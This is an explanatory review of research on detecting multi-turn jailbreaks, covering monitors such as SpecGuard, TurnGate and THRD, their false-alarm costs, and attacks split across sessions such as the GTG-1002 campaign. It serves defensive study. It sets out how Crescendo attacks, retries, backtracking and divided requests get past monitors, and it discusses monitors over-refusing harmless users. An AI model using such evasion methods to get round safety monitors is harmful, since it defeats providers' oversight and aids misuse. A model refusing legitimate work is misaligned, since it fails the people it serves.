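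The formula flagged 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and 1.2% of 10,066 harmless ones, nearly all of which were real ChatGPT conversations. But Corll assembled almost all the attacks from suspicious sentences in the same categories that the filter searches for. The filter flagged nothing on SafeMTData, a public set of gradual attacks written in innocuous language, because adding up scores doesn't help when every turn scores zero.

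The result also depends on a narrow choice of settings. When Corll tested other values for the 0.45 factor, raising it from 0.375 to 0.400 increased the detection rate from 77% to 90%. Two categories of phrase have a weight of 0.3, and at 0.400 a conversation that matches one of them at every turn has a score exactly equal to the threshold.

### Adding a learned risk estimate

SafeDream, the system built by Yan and colleagues, replaces word patterns with a classifier that reads a model's activations. It works before the model replies:

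1. The system runs the conversation, including the latest user message, through Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, and takes the activations from one layer.
2. It compresses them into 69 numbers. Five measure directions that earlier research linked to refusal, and training determines the other 64.
3. A small network converts these numbers into a risk score, and CUSUM adds it to the total.
4. If the total is high but still under the threshold, a second network simulates the next three turns. It does this eight times with attack messages and eight times with harmless ones, all from the training data. The system raises an early alarm if the simulated attacks end with much higher totals.

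The fourth step measures how easily an attack could succeed from this point in the conversation, not whether the user intends one. A harmless conversation on a dangerous subject might be just as easy to exploit as a malicious one.

Yan and colleagues measure early warning by the lead, which is the number of turns between the alarm and the first reply that at least two of three classifiers label harmful. They compare SafeDream with eight other defences, including TARS, which trains the chat model itself to reason about safety. Each false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations, matched to the attacks by topic, that a defence flags.

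| Test set | SafeDream, false positives | SafeDream, lead in turns | TARS, false positives | TARS, lead in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 7.9% | 1.11 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| SafeDialBench | 6.6% | 1.20 | 5.7% | 0.55 |
| SafeMTData | 8.0% | 1.06 | 4.2% | 0.31 |

The five guard models that judged each turn separately had negative leads on all three sets, meaning that on average their alarms came after the harmful reply. *SpecGuard* quotes SafeDream's published detection rates as 91.8% on SafeDialBench and 89.7% on SafeMTData.

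The extra turn of warning has limited value because SafeDream acts before the model replies, so an alarm on the turn of the harmful reply would still be in time. An alarm one turn earlier gives some margin for error but also withholds a reply that the classifiers rated acceptable. SafeDream produced more false alarms than TARS on every test set.

The system's scores come from five-fold cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train on four fifths of the data and test on the rest. These scores measure how well the system recognises attacks resembling those in its training data, not how well it would recognise a new kind of attack.

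### Weighing the latest message against the history

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use prompts instead of training a classifier. A language model makes three judgments:

1. It rates the risk of the current message, *R*, from 1 to 5.
2. It reads the whole conversation and labels it safe or unsafe.
3. After some of the replies, it judges whether the reply may have helped with something harmful.

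The score for the current turn is

*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4)·√(*αH*² + *βP*²)

*H* is a fixed penalty if the model labelled the conversation unsafe at the previous turn, and zero otherwise. *P* is the same penalty if the previous reply may have helped, and *α* and *β* set their weights. The bracket gives the history full weight when the current message looks harmless (*R* = 1), half weight when *R* = 3 and none when *R* = 5. For example, if the square root is 2, a message rated 1 scores 3 and a message rated 3 scores 4. This suits Crescendo, where history matters most when the latest message looks innocent.

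A low score leads to a normal answer, a medium score to a cautious one and a high score to a refusal. After one refusal, THRD refuses all later messages in that conversation without checking them.

Unlike CUSUM, this formula doesn't add up scores across turns. THRD takes older turns into account by rereading the conversation in step 2. Its only explicit measure of a trend is an extra penalty meant for scores that rise over three turns. But the condition, as Ma and colleagues write it, also includes scores that stay level, so a harmless conversation with the same low rating at every turn would receive the penalty too.

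They tested THRD on two small models from 2024 against X-Teaming and Tempest, an attack that explores many branches of a conversation. PROACT is a single-turn defence that they applied separately at every turn. These are attack success rates on HarmBench goals:

| Model and attack | No defence | PROACT | THRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, X-Teaming | 100% | 63.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, X-Teaming | 86.7% | 47.4% | 1.6% |
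| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tempest | 84.3% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, Tempest | 84.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

PROACT keeps no record of the conversation but did almost as well as THRD against Tempest, so checking the history made a real difference only against X-Teaming. The X-Teaming comparison doesn't isolate the effect of history, because THRD also refuses permanently after one alarm. Testing PROACT with the same permanent refusal would show how much of the gap comes from that rule.

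The evidence on false alarms has a larger gap, because it comes from standalone questions that give THRD no history to weigh. THRD raised refusals of the harmless XSTest questions from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama. Ma and colleagues trace most of the false alarms to single words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. These results don't show how often THRD would wrongly shut down a harmless 20-turn conversation, which is the error that does the most harm when a refusal is permanent.

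The third judgment also comes late, because THRD checks a reply after the user has received it and uses the result at the next turn. Ma and colleagues argue that one partly helpful reply rarely completes an attack. That is less reassuring if a single reply contains all the dangerous detail, as in the invented four-turn conversation in the previous section.

*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticises THRD and TurnGate, a monitor described below, for reducing a conversation to a single score. It proposes separate checks on intent, context and consistency before the model answers, and a fourth check on the reply. Any one of them can block the answer. Separate checks make it easier to see why a monitor acted, but their false alarms add up. If four independent checks each wrongly flagged 2% of harmless turns, nearly 8% would be flagged in total.

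### Rules over recorded facts

SpecGuard, from October 2026, converts each turn into a list of facts and checks the list against rules about forbidden sequences. It has no risk score to tune. It uses 52 fixed text matchers to find evidence such as a request for exact quantities, a numbered list of steps or a refusal, then combines this evidence into 15 kinds of fact. Six describe the user's message, seven the reply and two the earlier conversation.

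Ten rules then state which combinations count as violations. Four look within one turn and six relate one turn to the next. They use temporal logic, a notation that engineers use to specify how a system may behave over time. One rule describes partial help followed by escalation:

**F**(partial help ∧ **X**((continuation ∨ escalation) ∧ *Q*))

**F** means "at some turn", **X** means "at the next turn", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". In words, the assistant gives incomplete help at some turn; at the next turn the user asks it to continue or asks for something more specific, and the reply meets condition *Q*:

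*Q* = substantive content ∧ (steps ∨ specific method ∨ enabling information ∨ targeted content) ∧ ¬refusal

The sign ¬ means "not". To check the rule, SpecGuard only has to store whether the previous turn contained partial help. If the next turn completes the pattern, SpecGuard raises an alarm. If it doesn't, SpecGuard drops the half-finished match unless that turn also contains partial help.

A conversation violates a rule only if the assistant gives substantive help. The same harmful request can lead to a refusal, general safety information or usable instructions, and only the instructions count as a violation and set off the monitor. In live use, SpecGuard holds each reply until it has checked it against the rules, so it can still block harmful help. But it can't warn that a conversation is heading towards harm before the assistant has written a reply that gives such help.

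*SpecGuard* compares the system with four guard models on the same conversations. The guard models judged each turn separately, and a single flagged turn flagged the whole conversation. Each cell shows the share of attack conversations detected, then the share of harmless ones flagged.

| Monitor | SafeDialBench, Chinese | SafeDialBench, English | SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 98.4% / 2.8% | 96.9% / 10.7% | 90.7% / 3.6% |
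| GuardReasoner 8B | 62.7% / 3.0% | 47.5% / 1.8% | 58.3% / 6.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 29.2% / 1.2% | 48.8% / 0.9% | 53.9% / 2.2% |
| BingoGuard 8B | 22.4% / 1.2% | 15.9% / 1.8% | 5.6% / 7.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 8.7% / 0.7% | 9.5% / 0.2% | 13.5% / 1.7% |

Some of this gap comes from the monitors' different thresholds. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. On the English set, the AUC was 0.901 for ShieldGemma and 0.943 for SpecGuard. ShieldGemma detected under a tenth of the attacks, but it would have detected far more with a lower threshold.

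A second experiment provides better evidence that the relations between turns matter. It switched the six cross-turn rules on and off while keeping the extracted facts fixed. On SafeMTData, the cross-turn rules caught another 184 of 1,680 attacks (11%), with five extra false alarms. On the English SafeDialBench, they caught another 172 of 2,005, with 14 extra false alarms, and on the Chinese set they caught only another 25 of 1,981. In all three sets, most attacks therefore broke a single-turn rule, although one of those rules also uses a fact about the earlier conversation.

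SpecGuard's fixed text patterns work surprisingly well, catching 90.7% on SafeMTData, where Corll's patterns caught nothing. Corll's system searches user messages for attempts to override instructions, while SpecGuard also searches the replies for harmful detail. SpecGuard's developers wrote the patterns using other datasets and fixed them before the evaluation, which reduces the risk that they fit the test data. Independent tests on newly written attacks would still be valuable, particularly with Crescendo, because at least half of the ten rules require the user to state or pursue a concrete harmful objective, which Crescendo users avoid doing.

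SpecGuard's results don't show that it is better than SafeDream, even on test sets with the same names, because the harmless conversations in those sets can differ in difficulty. They clearly did for SafeMTData, where WildGuard wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless conversations in SpecGuard's test and 19.4% in SafeDream's. Yan and colleagues had created their own topic-matched harmless conversations for the SafeDream test.

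With rules, a reviewer can check each alarm because it comes with the rule, the turns and the words that triggered it. The developers also prove that the software applies the rules correctly to the list of facts, but the proof doesn't cover mistakes in extracting those facts from the text.

### The turn that completes a harmful capability

SafeDream's tests treat an alarm before the harmful reply as a success. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, treat a block that comes too early as an error, because the user loses replies that would have been safe. Their monitor, TurnGate, looks for the closure turn, which is the first turn at which the conversation contains enough information for a capable person to carry out the harmful goal:

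*t** = the smallest *t* for which Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) = 1

Here *g* is the harmful goal, and *x*ₜ contains the earlier conversation, the latest message and the model's unsent reply. Suff equals 1 if that information is sufficient for the goal, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a procedure has five essential parts and the first four replies have each supplied a different one. The fifth turn is the closure turn if the model's reply supplies the last part, but that turn doesn't reach closure if the model answers only in general terms. The user's messages are the same in both cases, so a monitor that reads only those messages can't tell the two conversations apart.

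At every turn, TurnGate rereads *x*ₜ and either passes or blocks the unsent reply. Its training rewards depend on the timing:

| Conversation | TurnGate's decision | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Blocks at the closure turn | Full reward |
| Harmful | Blocks earlier | Penalty, smaller the closer the block is to closure |
| Harmful | Lets the closure turn pass | Penalty for a miss |
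| Harmless | Never blocks | Full reward |
| Harmless | Blocks | Penalty for a false positive |

Under one version of the early penalty, a block at turn 3 when closure comes at turn 4 costs a quarter of the maximum.

To create training data, Shen and colleagues had an automated attacker pursue 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity. It asked innocent-looking questions, changed its approach when the model refused, and stopped when an evaluator judged that it had gathered enough. The researchers paired these with 400 harmless goals that use the same technical vocabulary. They generated 20 conversations for each goal, 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless in total. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, first on labelled turns and then with reinforcement learning.

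Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate detected harmful intent substantially better than earlier monitors while keeping refusals of harmless users low. They report that this also held for other subjects, attack methods and target models. They tested it on recorded conversations and in live contests with adaptive attackers. In their setup, one block ends the conversation, so the attacker can't rephrase and continue from the same point.

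The closure turn is a clear target, but identifying it requires a difficult judgment about what a capable person could do with the information. If the system waits until then to block a reply, the user keeps every earlier piece, so the block achieves little when the missing piece is easy to find in a textbook or online. Shen and colleagues describe closure as the point where the transfer of capability becomes irreversible, which assumes that the conversation is the user's only source.

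### Rewards from the current turn

In TurnGate's original training, the signal for each decision includes the rewards from every later turn. Wei and colleagues tested whether this is necessary by limiting the sum to at most *K* later turns:

signal at turn *i* = *r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*ᵢ₊*ₖ*

With *K* at 0, TurnGate learns each decision only from that decision's own reward. At the original threshold of 0.5, versions with a longer window generally performed better. The difference nearly disappeared when Wei and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the best threshold for each version. The versions' F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, then had a standard deviation of only 0.16 percentage points. The version with *K* at 0 did almost as well as the original.

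This doesn't mean a monitor can ignore earlier turns, because every version still read the whole conversation before each decision. Only the training signal changed. The reward for the current turn also reflects the history, since it depends on whether the conversation has reached closure. All the versions started from the same model, which had already learned from labels on individual turns.

The result does suggest that developers can train such a monitor with a simpler signal. It also suggests that comparing monitors at one fixed threshold can mislead, since monitors that look very different there may perform alike once each has a suitable threshold. Measuring how much TurnGate needs the history would require hiding the earlier turns from it. Switching off SpecGuard's cross-turn rules comes closer to that test.

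### Reading long conversations cheaply

TurnGate rereads everything at each turn, which becomes expensive as conversations grow. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every token can attend to every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, reduce this by reading in two stages:

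1. A small language model reads each message separately and produces a summary vector, along with a vector for each token.
2. A second network compares the summaries to find patterns such as escalation or a return to a refused topic. It can also look up individual tokens in any message before it gives the conversation a single probability of being a jailbreak.

The system processes at most 24 messages of 256 tokens each. Processing them as one text would take 6,144² (about 38 million) comparisons per layer. Processing them separately takes 24 × 256² (about 1.6 million), and the second stage adds relatively few.

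Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler tested the system on 14,038 conversations. It detected 92.1% of the jailbreaks, and 95.9% of its alarms were correct. If half of the conversations were jailbreaks, its false-positive rate would be about 4%. The researchers report that its false-positive rate was half that of Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other systems they tried. Letting the system look up individual tokens lowered its false-positive rate by 2.26 percentage points.

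Hu and colleagues' system is meant for long conversations, but its length limits are tight. It keeps only the last 24 turns, which is 12 exchanges because each message counts as a turn. It also cuts off each message at 256 tokens, although the average reply in Anthropic's sample of Claude.ai requests was about 600. A many-shot prompt arrives as one message, so the system keeps only about one average shot of it. The design suits Crescendo conversations with short messages much better than many-shot jailbreaking.

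The training labels also apply to whole conversations, not individual turns. The system can score a conversation after each new message, but it wasn't specifically trained to flag an attack early.

### Carrying a single-turn detector over

All of these designs cost effort to build, so a provider might prefer to reuse a detector that already works on single prompts. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested this with GradSafe. That detector adds a compliant opening such as "Sure" to a prompt and computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's weights would have to change to make that opening more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients in a safety-trained model. GradSafe therefore measures the angle between the new gradient and a reference direction *g* from known harmful prompts:

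*S* = cos(gradient for this prompt, *g*)

To apply the detector to conversations, the researchers scored every run of one or more consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They did not give the detector the model's replies. They ran the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model.

A three-message window separated the 537 human-written attacks in the MHJ dataset from harmless conversations with an AUC of 0.98. The harmless conversations were 183 short, tidy exchanges that another model had written about subjects such as cooking and travel. When the researchers replaced them with 2,000 real conversations of similar length to the attacks, the AUC fell to 0.76. The alarm threshold that had worked on the tidy conversations flagged more than 90% of the real ones. Any monitor tested only on synthetic harmless conversations could have the same problem.

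On realistic traffic, the detector worked best when it scored single messages, and longer windows made its results worse. Sheta and colleagues suggest that the harmless messages in a longer window add noise and pull the gradient away from the reference direction. On Qwen 2.5 7B, scoring the full history worked best instead, but the detector was barely better than chance at any window length.

The researchers also ran automated Crescendo attacks on 200 HarmBench goals. Of these, 51 failed because the attacker's prompt exceeded a length limit, and the other 149 succeeded. On the successful attacks, the AUC for single messages was 0.50, no better than chance. With longer windows, the attacks scored lower than ordinary harmless conversations. A detector that also read the replies might do better, but it could no longer act before the model had written anything.

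### Attackers who can respond to the monitor

A recorded conversation can't change when a monitor starts to suspect it, but a real attacker can try something else. The tests differ in how much they allowed for this:

| Monitor | Attacks in the tests | What the attacker could respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Corll's formula | Conversations assembled from existing sentences | Nothing |
| SafeDream, SpecGuard | Recorded conversations | Nothing |
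| Hierarchical attention | Labelled conversations | Nothing |
| GradSafe on conversations | Human-written attacks, and Crescendo aimed at the model alone | Nothing |
| THRD | X-Teaming and Tempest | Its cautious answers and refusals |
| TurnGate | Recorded conversations and live contests | The replies it let through, until the first block |

Even in the last two cases, responding to replies is a weaker test of the monitor than designing an attack with full knowledge of it. Machine learning defences that did well in their developers' tests have often failed once others designed attacks specifically against them.

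How much an attacker can learn about a monitor depends on its design. SpecGuard's facts and rules are public. Its developers acknowledge that this could help people evade them, but argue that it helps defenders more because they can inspect and revise the rules. SafeDream's learned score is harder to interpret, but anyone who obtains a copy of the monitor could test messages against it in private. Sheta and colleagues assume that their attacker doesn't know the reference direction or the threshold, and make no claim about an attacker who optimises against the score.

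The attacker didn't need such knowledge to defeat the gradient detector. The Crescendo attacks it failed to distinguish from ordinary conversations targeted only the chat model, and the attacker couldn't see the detector's scores.

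## What happens after an alarm, and what monitoring costs

An attacker who can't see a monitor's scores can still see what the service does after an alarm and plan the next message accordingly. The service's response also determines how much harm a false alarm does. An unnecessary reminder may only make one answer stiffer, while a wrongly suspended account can deprive someone of a tool they work with every day.

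### Six responses

| Response | What the service does | What an attacker who edits and retries can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Block the reply | Shows a refusal or an error | Reword the message that failed |
| Hold the reply | Shows nothing until the monitor has checked the reply | Reword the message, without having seen any of the blocked text |
| Add a reminder | Attaches a safety instruction to the user's message | Reword the message if the answer becomes too cautious |
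| Hand over to a stricter model | Lets a second model answer, with the same conversation in its context | Return to a point before the hand-over, if the product allows it |
| End the conversation | Accepts no further messages there | Start again, or branch off from an earlier message |
| Refer the account for review | Passes the record to a person or another system | Finish the attack before the review takes place |

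Handing the conversation to a second model helps only if that model can resist the context that the first one helped to create. In the transfer test by Russinovich and colleagues, changing the model stopped some attacks but not others. The new model never saw the original replies in that test, but it would see them in a hand-over, which could make the attack harder to resist.

### What a retry is worth

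Russinovich and colleagues tested the value of retries by letting their automated attack withdraw and retry up to zero, five or ten messages per conversation on each of 15 tasks. The target was GPT-4, a model from 2023. Retries were unnecessary for political misinformation but important for the extremist manifesto, and doubling the conversation from ten rounds to 20 only partly replaced them.

The tool that automates Crescendo treats a block by a content filter like a refusal. It removes the failed message from the target model's history but keeps it in the attacker's notes, marked as refused or filtered, so the attacker can learn from each failure. With higher limits on rounds and retries, the attack also got past the Self-Reminder defence on a task that asked for a drug recipe.

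This matters more for a gradual attack than for a single prompt, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an attack needs the model to accept five messages, and each version of a message has a 70% chance of acceptance. If the first refusal ends the attack, it succeeds 17% of the time. If the attacker can edit and resend refused messages without limit, the attack always succeeds eventually. If the service counts refusals across all edited versions and permanently closes the conversation at the third, 65% of attacks succeed. Closing it at the second reduces that to 42%.

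So a limit on refusals has to be strict to make much difference, but a strict limit also catches people who rephrase a harmless question after the model wrongly refuses it.

### Conversations that the model can end

In August 2025, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its consumer chat products. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes the feature mainly as a precaution in case the models have welfare that matters, with some relevance to safeguards. Claude should end a conversation only after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to, and not when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

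After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't add messages to it but can start a new one immediately. Anthropic also lets the user edit an earlier message and continue from there, so that nobody loses a long and important conversation. Crescendo relies on the same kind of backtracking.

Crescendo would also rarely trigger the conversation-ending feature, because the attacker drops a refused request instead of insisting on it. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that the model kept chatting when a reporter deliberately tried to make it end the conversation. This was one informal attempt, but it fits Anthropic's description of the feature as a last resort.

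Some of the monitors in the previous section assume that an alarm effectively ends the conversation. TurnGate's tests stop at the first block, and THRD refuses everything after one refusal. Their results may not carry over to a product that lets users branch off from a point before the alarm. In *SpecGuard*, a broken rule stays broken for the rest of the conversation, but a branch that starts before the violation doesn't contain it. The provider has to decide whether the alarm still applies in the new branch.

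### Reminders and the complaints about them

Anthropic also adds reminders to conversations. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, dated 16 April 2026, lists six that the company may send when a classifier flags a message or another condition is met. One is a long-conversation reminder, meant to help Claude remember its instructions. Anthropic places it at the end of the user's message, close to the reply. Chen and colleagues found that an added refusal also worked best there against many-shot jailbreaking. Because users can type fake reminders, the prompt states that real ones never loosen Claude's restrictions.

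Other rules in the same prompt require Claude to be more cautious for the rest of a conversation. After refusing a request for child safety reasons, Claude should treat every later request with extreme caution. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, it should give no precise diet or exercise figures from then on. But if the user edits out the message that caused the concern, Claude can no longer see the reason for caution unless separate software has kept a record.

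The long-conversation reminder annoyed some users. The angriest account is *The Long Conversation Problem*, an undated opinion piece by Fitzgerald in UX Magazine. He writes that users could read the reminder in Claude's displayed reasoning. The version he quotes told Claude to skip praise, look for flaws in the user's ideas and watch for signs of mania or psychosis. One user complained that every long conversation turned into a discussion of the reminders.

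Fitzgerald does not say how many people were affected. His remedies also conflict, because he wants safety measures to work invisibly but wants users to be clearly told about them and able to opt out, which would let attackers opt out as well. His complaint that the reminder appeared regardless of topic is harder to dismiss, because a reminder triggered by length alone burdens every long conversation to reach the few it is meant for.

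Anthropic's reported replies are about a related habit, Claude's tendency to tell users to go to bed, sometimes in the morning. According to Noqta, a technology site, Anthropic employee Sam McAllister called it "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models. In Gadget Review's *Anthropic Explains Why AI Bot Claude Tells Users To Go To Sleep*, he concedes that Claude can be too coddling.

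The cause is uncertain. Noqta blames the long-conversation reminder and the wellbeing section of the system prompt, but the April version of that section doesn't mention sleep. An outside commentator suggested to Fortune (2026) that a nearly full context window might encourage closing phrases, but said only further research by Anthropic could settle the question.

### False alarms in long conversations

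A monitor that runs at every turn has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless 50-turn conversations with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%

To keep that share at 1%, the rate per turn would have to be about 0.02%, or one turn in 5,000. In a trial, Anthropic's newest classifiers flagged one query in 2,000. Under the same assumption, that rate would affect about 2.5% of 50-turn conversations.

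In practice, false alarms aren't independent, because whatever triggers one usually comes up again. A nurse who asks about overdoses, for example, is likely to be flagged repeatedly. In the extreme case, the monitor wrongly flags every turn of 1% of conversations and none in the rest, so few people get false alarms, but those who do get one every time they write.

### Why most alarms are wrong

Attacks are also rare compared with ordinary use. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and the monitor catches 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless conversations. A million conversations then contain:

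- 100 attacks, of which the monitor catches 90
- 999,900 harmless conversations, of which it flags about 5,000

Only 90 of roughly 5,090 alarms are correct, or 1.8%. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 424 hours. The attack rate is an assumption, and it would be higher for an account with a record of refusals. But the 0.5% false-positive rate is lower than most of the conversation monitors in the previous section achieved in their own tests.

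Improving the detection rate hardly helps, since catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of correct alarms to only 2%. Adding a second monitor helps much more. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and clears 99% of the false ones, 81 true alarms and about 50 false ones remain, so 62% of the remaining alarms are correct. This assumes that the second monitor doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, which is doubtful if both were trained on similar data.

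When 1.8% of flagged conversations are real attacks, a provider can reasonably respond to an alarm with a closer check or a more careful answer. Suspending accounts automatically would penalize the users behind more than 50 innocent conversations for every real attack.

### Harmless conversations about sensitive subjects

Most conversations never involve dangerous-sounding material, so an average over all traffic barely reflects how monitoring affects people who work with it. Miah and colleagues, who developed TRACE, tested this effect with harmless prompts that sound risky, 2,077 from PHTest and 250 from XSTest. The table shows how many the model answered in full.

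| Defence on Llama 3.1 8B | PHTest | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Self-Reminder | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted to conversations | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | 71.1% | 86.4% |
| STAIR | 44.1% | 62.0% |
| TRACE | 93.0% | 93.6% |

The measured drop in full answers depends considerably on the test set. With Red-Queen-Guard, full answers fell by six percentage points on XSTest and by 22 on PHTest. Llama Guard 3 reduced usefulness only slightly, but Miah and colleagues found that Crescendo still succeeded against it on 49% of goals.

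All of these are single prompts, and the results don't separate medicine, security research and fiction. TRACE's training data includes 600 harmless conversations on sensitive topics that build gradually to a risky-sounding request. Testing on similar conversations, held out from training and sorted by profession, would show which professions are affected by false alarms.

Some refusals of legitimate work are deliberate. Under Anthropic's April 2026 prompt, Claude doesn't write malicious code in the consumer apps, and it can explain that the app doesn't permit this "even for legitimate purposes". A test that scores a monitor against the provider's rules would count that refusal as correct, even when it denies a security researcher a useful answer. The prompt is more permissive about fiction, allowing creative writing about invented characters but not about real public figures.

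A model can respond safely without refusing. For factual questions about suicide, the same prompt has Claude add a note offering to help find support. Anthropic says that users' intentions in such conversations are often ambiguous, so a monitor that can only allow or block will sometimes be wrong at any threshold.

### The cost of rereading

A history-aware monitor that rereads everything at each turn soon reads far more text than the conversation contains. With 50 turns of 400 tokens each, it reads 400 tokens at the first turn, 800 at the second and 20,000 at the last:

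400 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 400 × 1,275 = 510,000 tokens

If a monitor rereads the whole conversation at every turn, doubling the conversation from 50 turns (20,000 tokens) to 100 turns (40,000 tokens) roughly quadruples the total the monitor reads, to 2.02 million tokens. Caching reduces the computation by storing the processed form of old text, so the monitor processes each token only once. The monitor still has to compare new tokens with old ones, and the stored form takes up memory.

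Another way to save is to read the full history less often:

| What the monitor reads | Tokens over 50 turns |
|---|---|
| The new turn only | 20,000 |
| The new turn, plus the full history at 5.5% of turns | about 48,000 |
| The full history at every tenth turn | 60,000 |
| The full history at every turn | 510,000 |

In Anthropic's trial, the first stage passed on 5.5% of traffic, and the estimate assumes that early and late turns are equally likely to be passed on. Each saving could let a Crescendo attack go undetected. A first stage that checks only the new turn may never find anything suspicious to pass on, and a three-turn Crescendo attack ends before a check at the tenth turn. Anthropic's linear probe avoids the first problem because the activations it reads already reflect the whole conversation.

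A monitor can also store its conclusions instead of the text. CUSUM stores only one running total. *SpecGuard* turns each of its ten rules into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as each turn arrives, so the stored state doesn't grow with the conversation. The same automata can also check old transcripts. But stored state contains only what the designers chose to record. For example, the monitor needs the original text to detect that a harmless-looking first question has become significant at turn 20.

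### The delay from holding replies

Chat products usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. *SpecGuard* instead holds the complete reply in a private buffer and releases it only if no rule has been broken. The average reply in Anthropic's sample is about 600 tokens, which takes six seconds to write at an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second. The user would see nothing during those six seconds and the check that follows, although the complete reply would arrive hardly later than it does when displayed as it is written.

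Checking in batches shortens the wait. If the service holds back 50 tokens at a time, the first words appear after about half a second plus the time the first check takes. But the user may see part of a harmful reply before the monitor detects it.

Defences that make the model reason before it answers cause a different delay. At the same assumed speed, TRACE's 250 or so extra tokens per harmless turn take 2.5 seconds. Miah and colleagues report that STAIR averages 594 tokens, which would take about six seconds. The slowest 5% of STAIR's turns would take more than 12 seconds. TRACE generates more tokens when it detects a possible attack, averaging 640 before a limited answer during an attack, so its longest delays fall mainly on attackers and on users it mistakes for them.

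Holding each step for a check matters less to users of agents, who may not be watching the text appear. Still, a half-second delay on each of 200 steps makes a task 100 seconds longer. In return, holding each step lets the monitor check an action before the agent carries it out, which matters a great deal when the action is sending an email or a payment that can't be taken back.

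## Attacks that no single conversation shows

Checking each step of an agent's work before it proceeds helps only if the harm is visible in what the monitor reads. Someone can split a goal across several sessions, accounts or companies so that each conversation is harmless on its own, then combine the answers elsewhere. Even a monitor that judged each conversation perfectly would pass them all.

### Harmless parts of a harmful goal

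*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for agents and uses a model to split each task into subtasks. Three guard models, shown each subtask by itself, labelled about 97% of the subtasks harmless. That label was probably right for most of them, so a better guard model that still saw only one subtask at a time would hardly help.

An attacker can also divide the work between models. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, consider someone who has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong commercial one. The weak model splits the question and combines the answers, and the strong model sees only the parts. They call the attacker's gain uplift:

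Δ(*T*) = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak)

Here *r*(attack) is the share of the harmful tasks in *T* that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and *r*(weak) is the share that the weak model completes alone. The strong model's help adds nothing on tasks the weak model can already do.

The researchers therefore selected 50 biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

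| Strong model | Asked directly | Crescendo | Divided questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 52.7% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% | 82.0% |

Dividing a request helped attackers most against the models that refused most often. GPT-5 largely resisted Crescendo but still helped produce answers it would have refused to give. The questions were multiple-choice, so some correct answers may have been guesses. The models all date from 2024 or 2025.

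An attacker can also send the parts to different companies, so each holds only a fragment of the evidence. Anything the attacker does with an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any provider.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known real case is an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

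The attackers built software around Claude Code that split the operation into narrow technical tasks for separate Claude agents, tracked progress and combined the results across sessions. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The attackers also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Genuine testers do much the same work, so the false claim could have misled a monitor even in a session with plainly intrusive steps.

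Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) write in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that the company identified the misuse by connecting evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic's own description is vaguer and does not give the number of accounts or explain which signal came first.

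Outside critics mostly questioned how much the AI had done and objected to how little Anthropic had published. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other organisations recognise an attacker. He also said that the techniques were standard and that existing tools can detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had stepped in.

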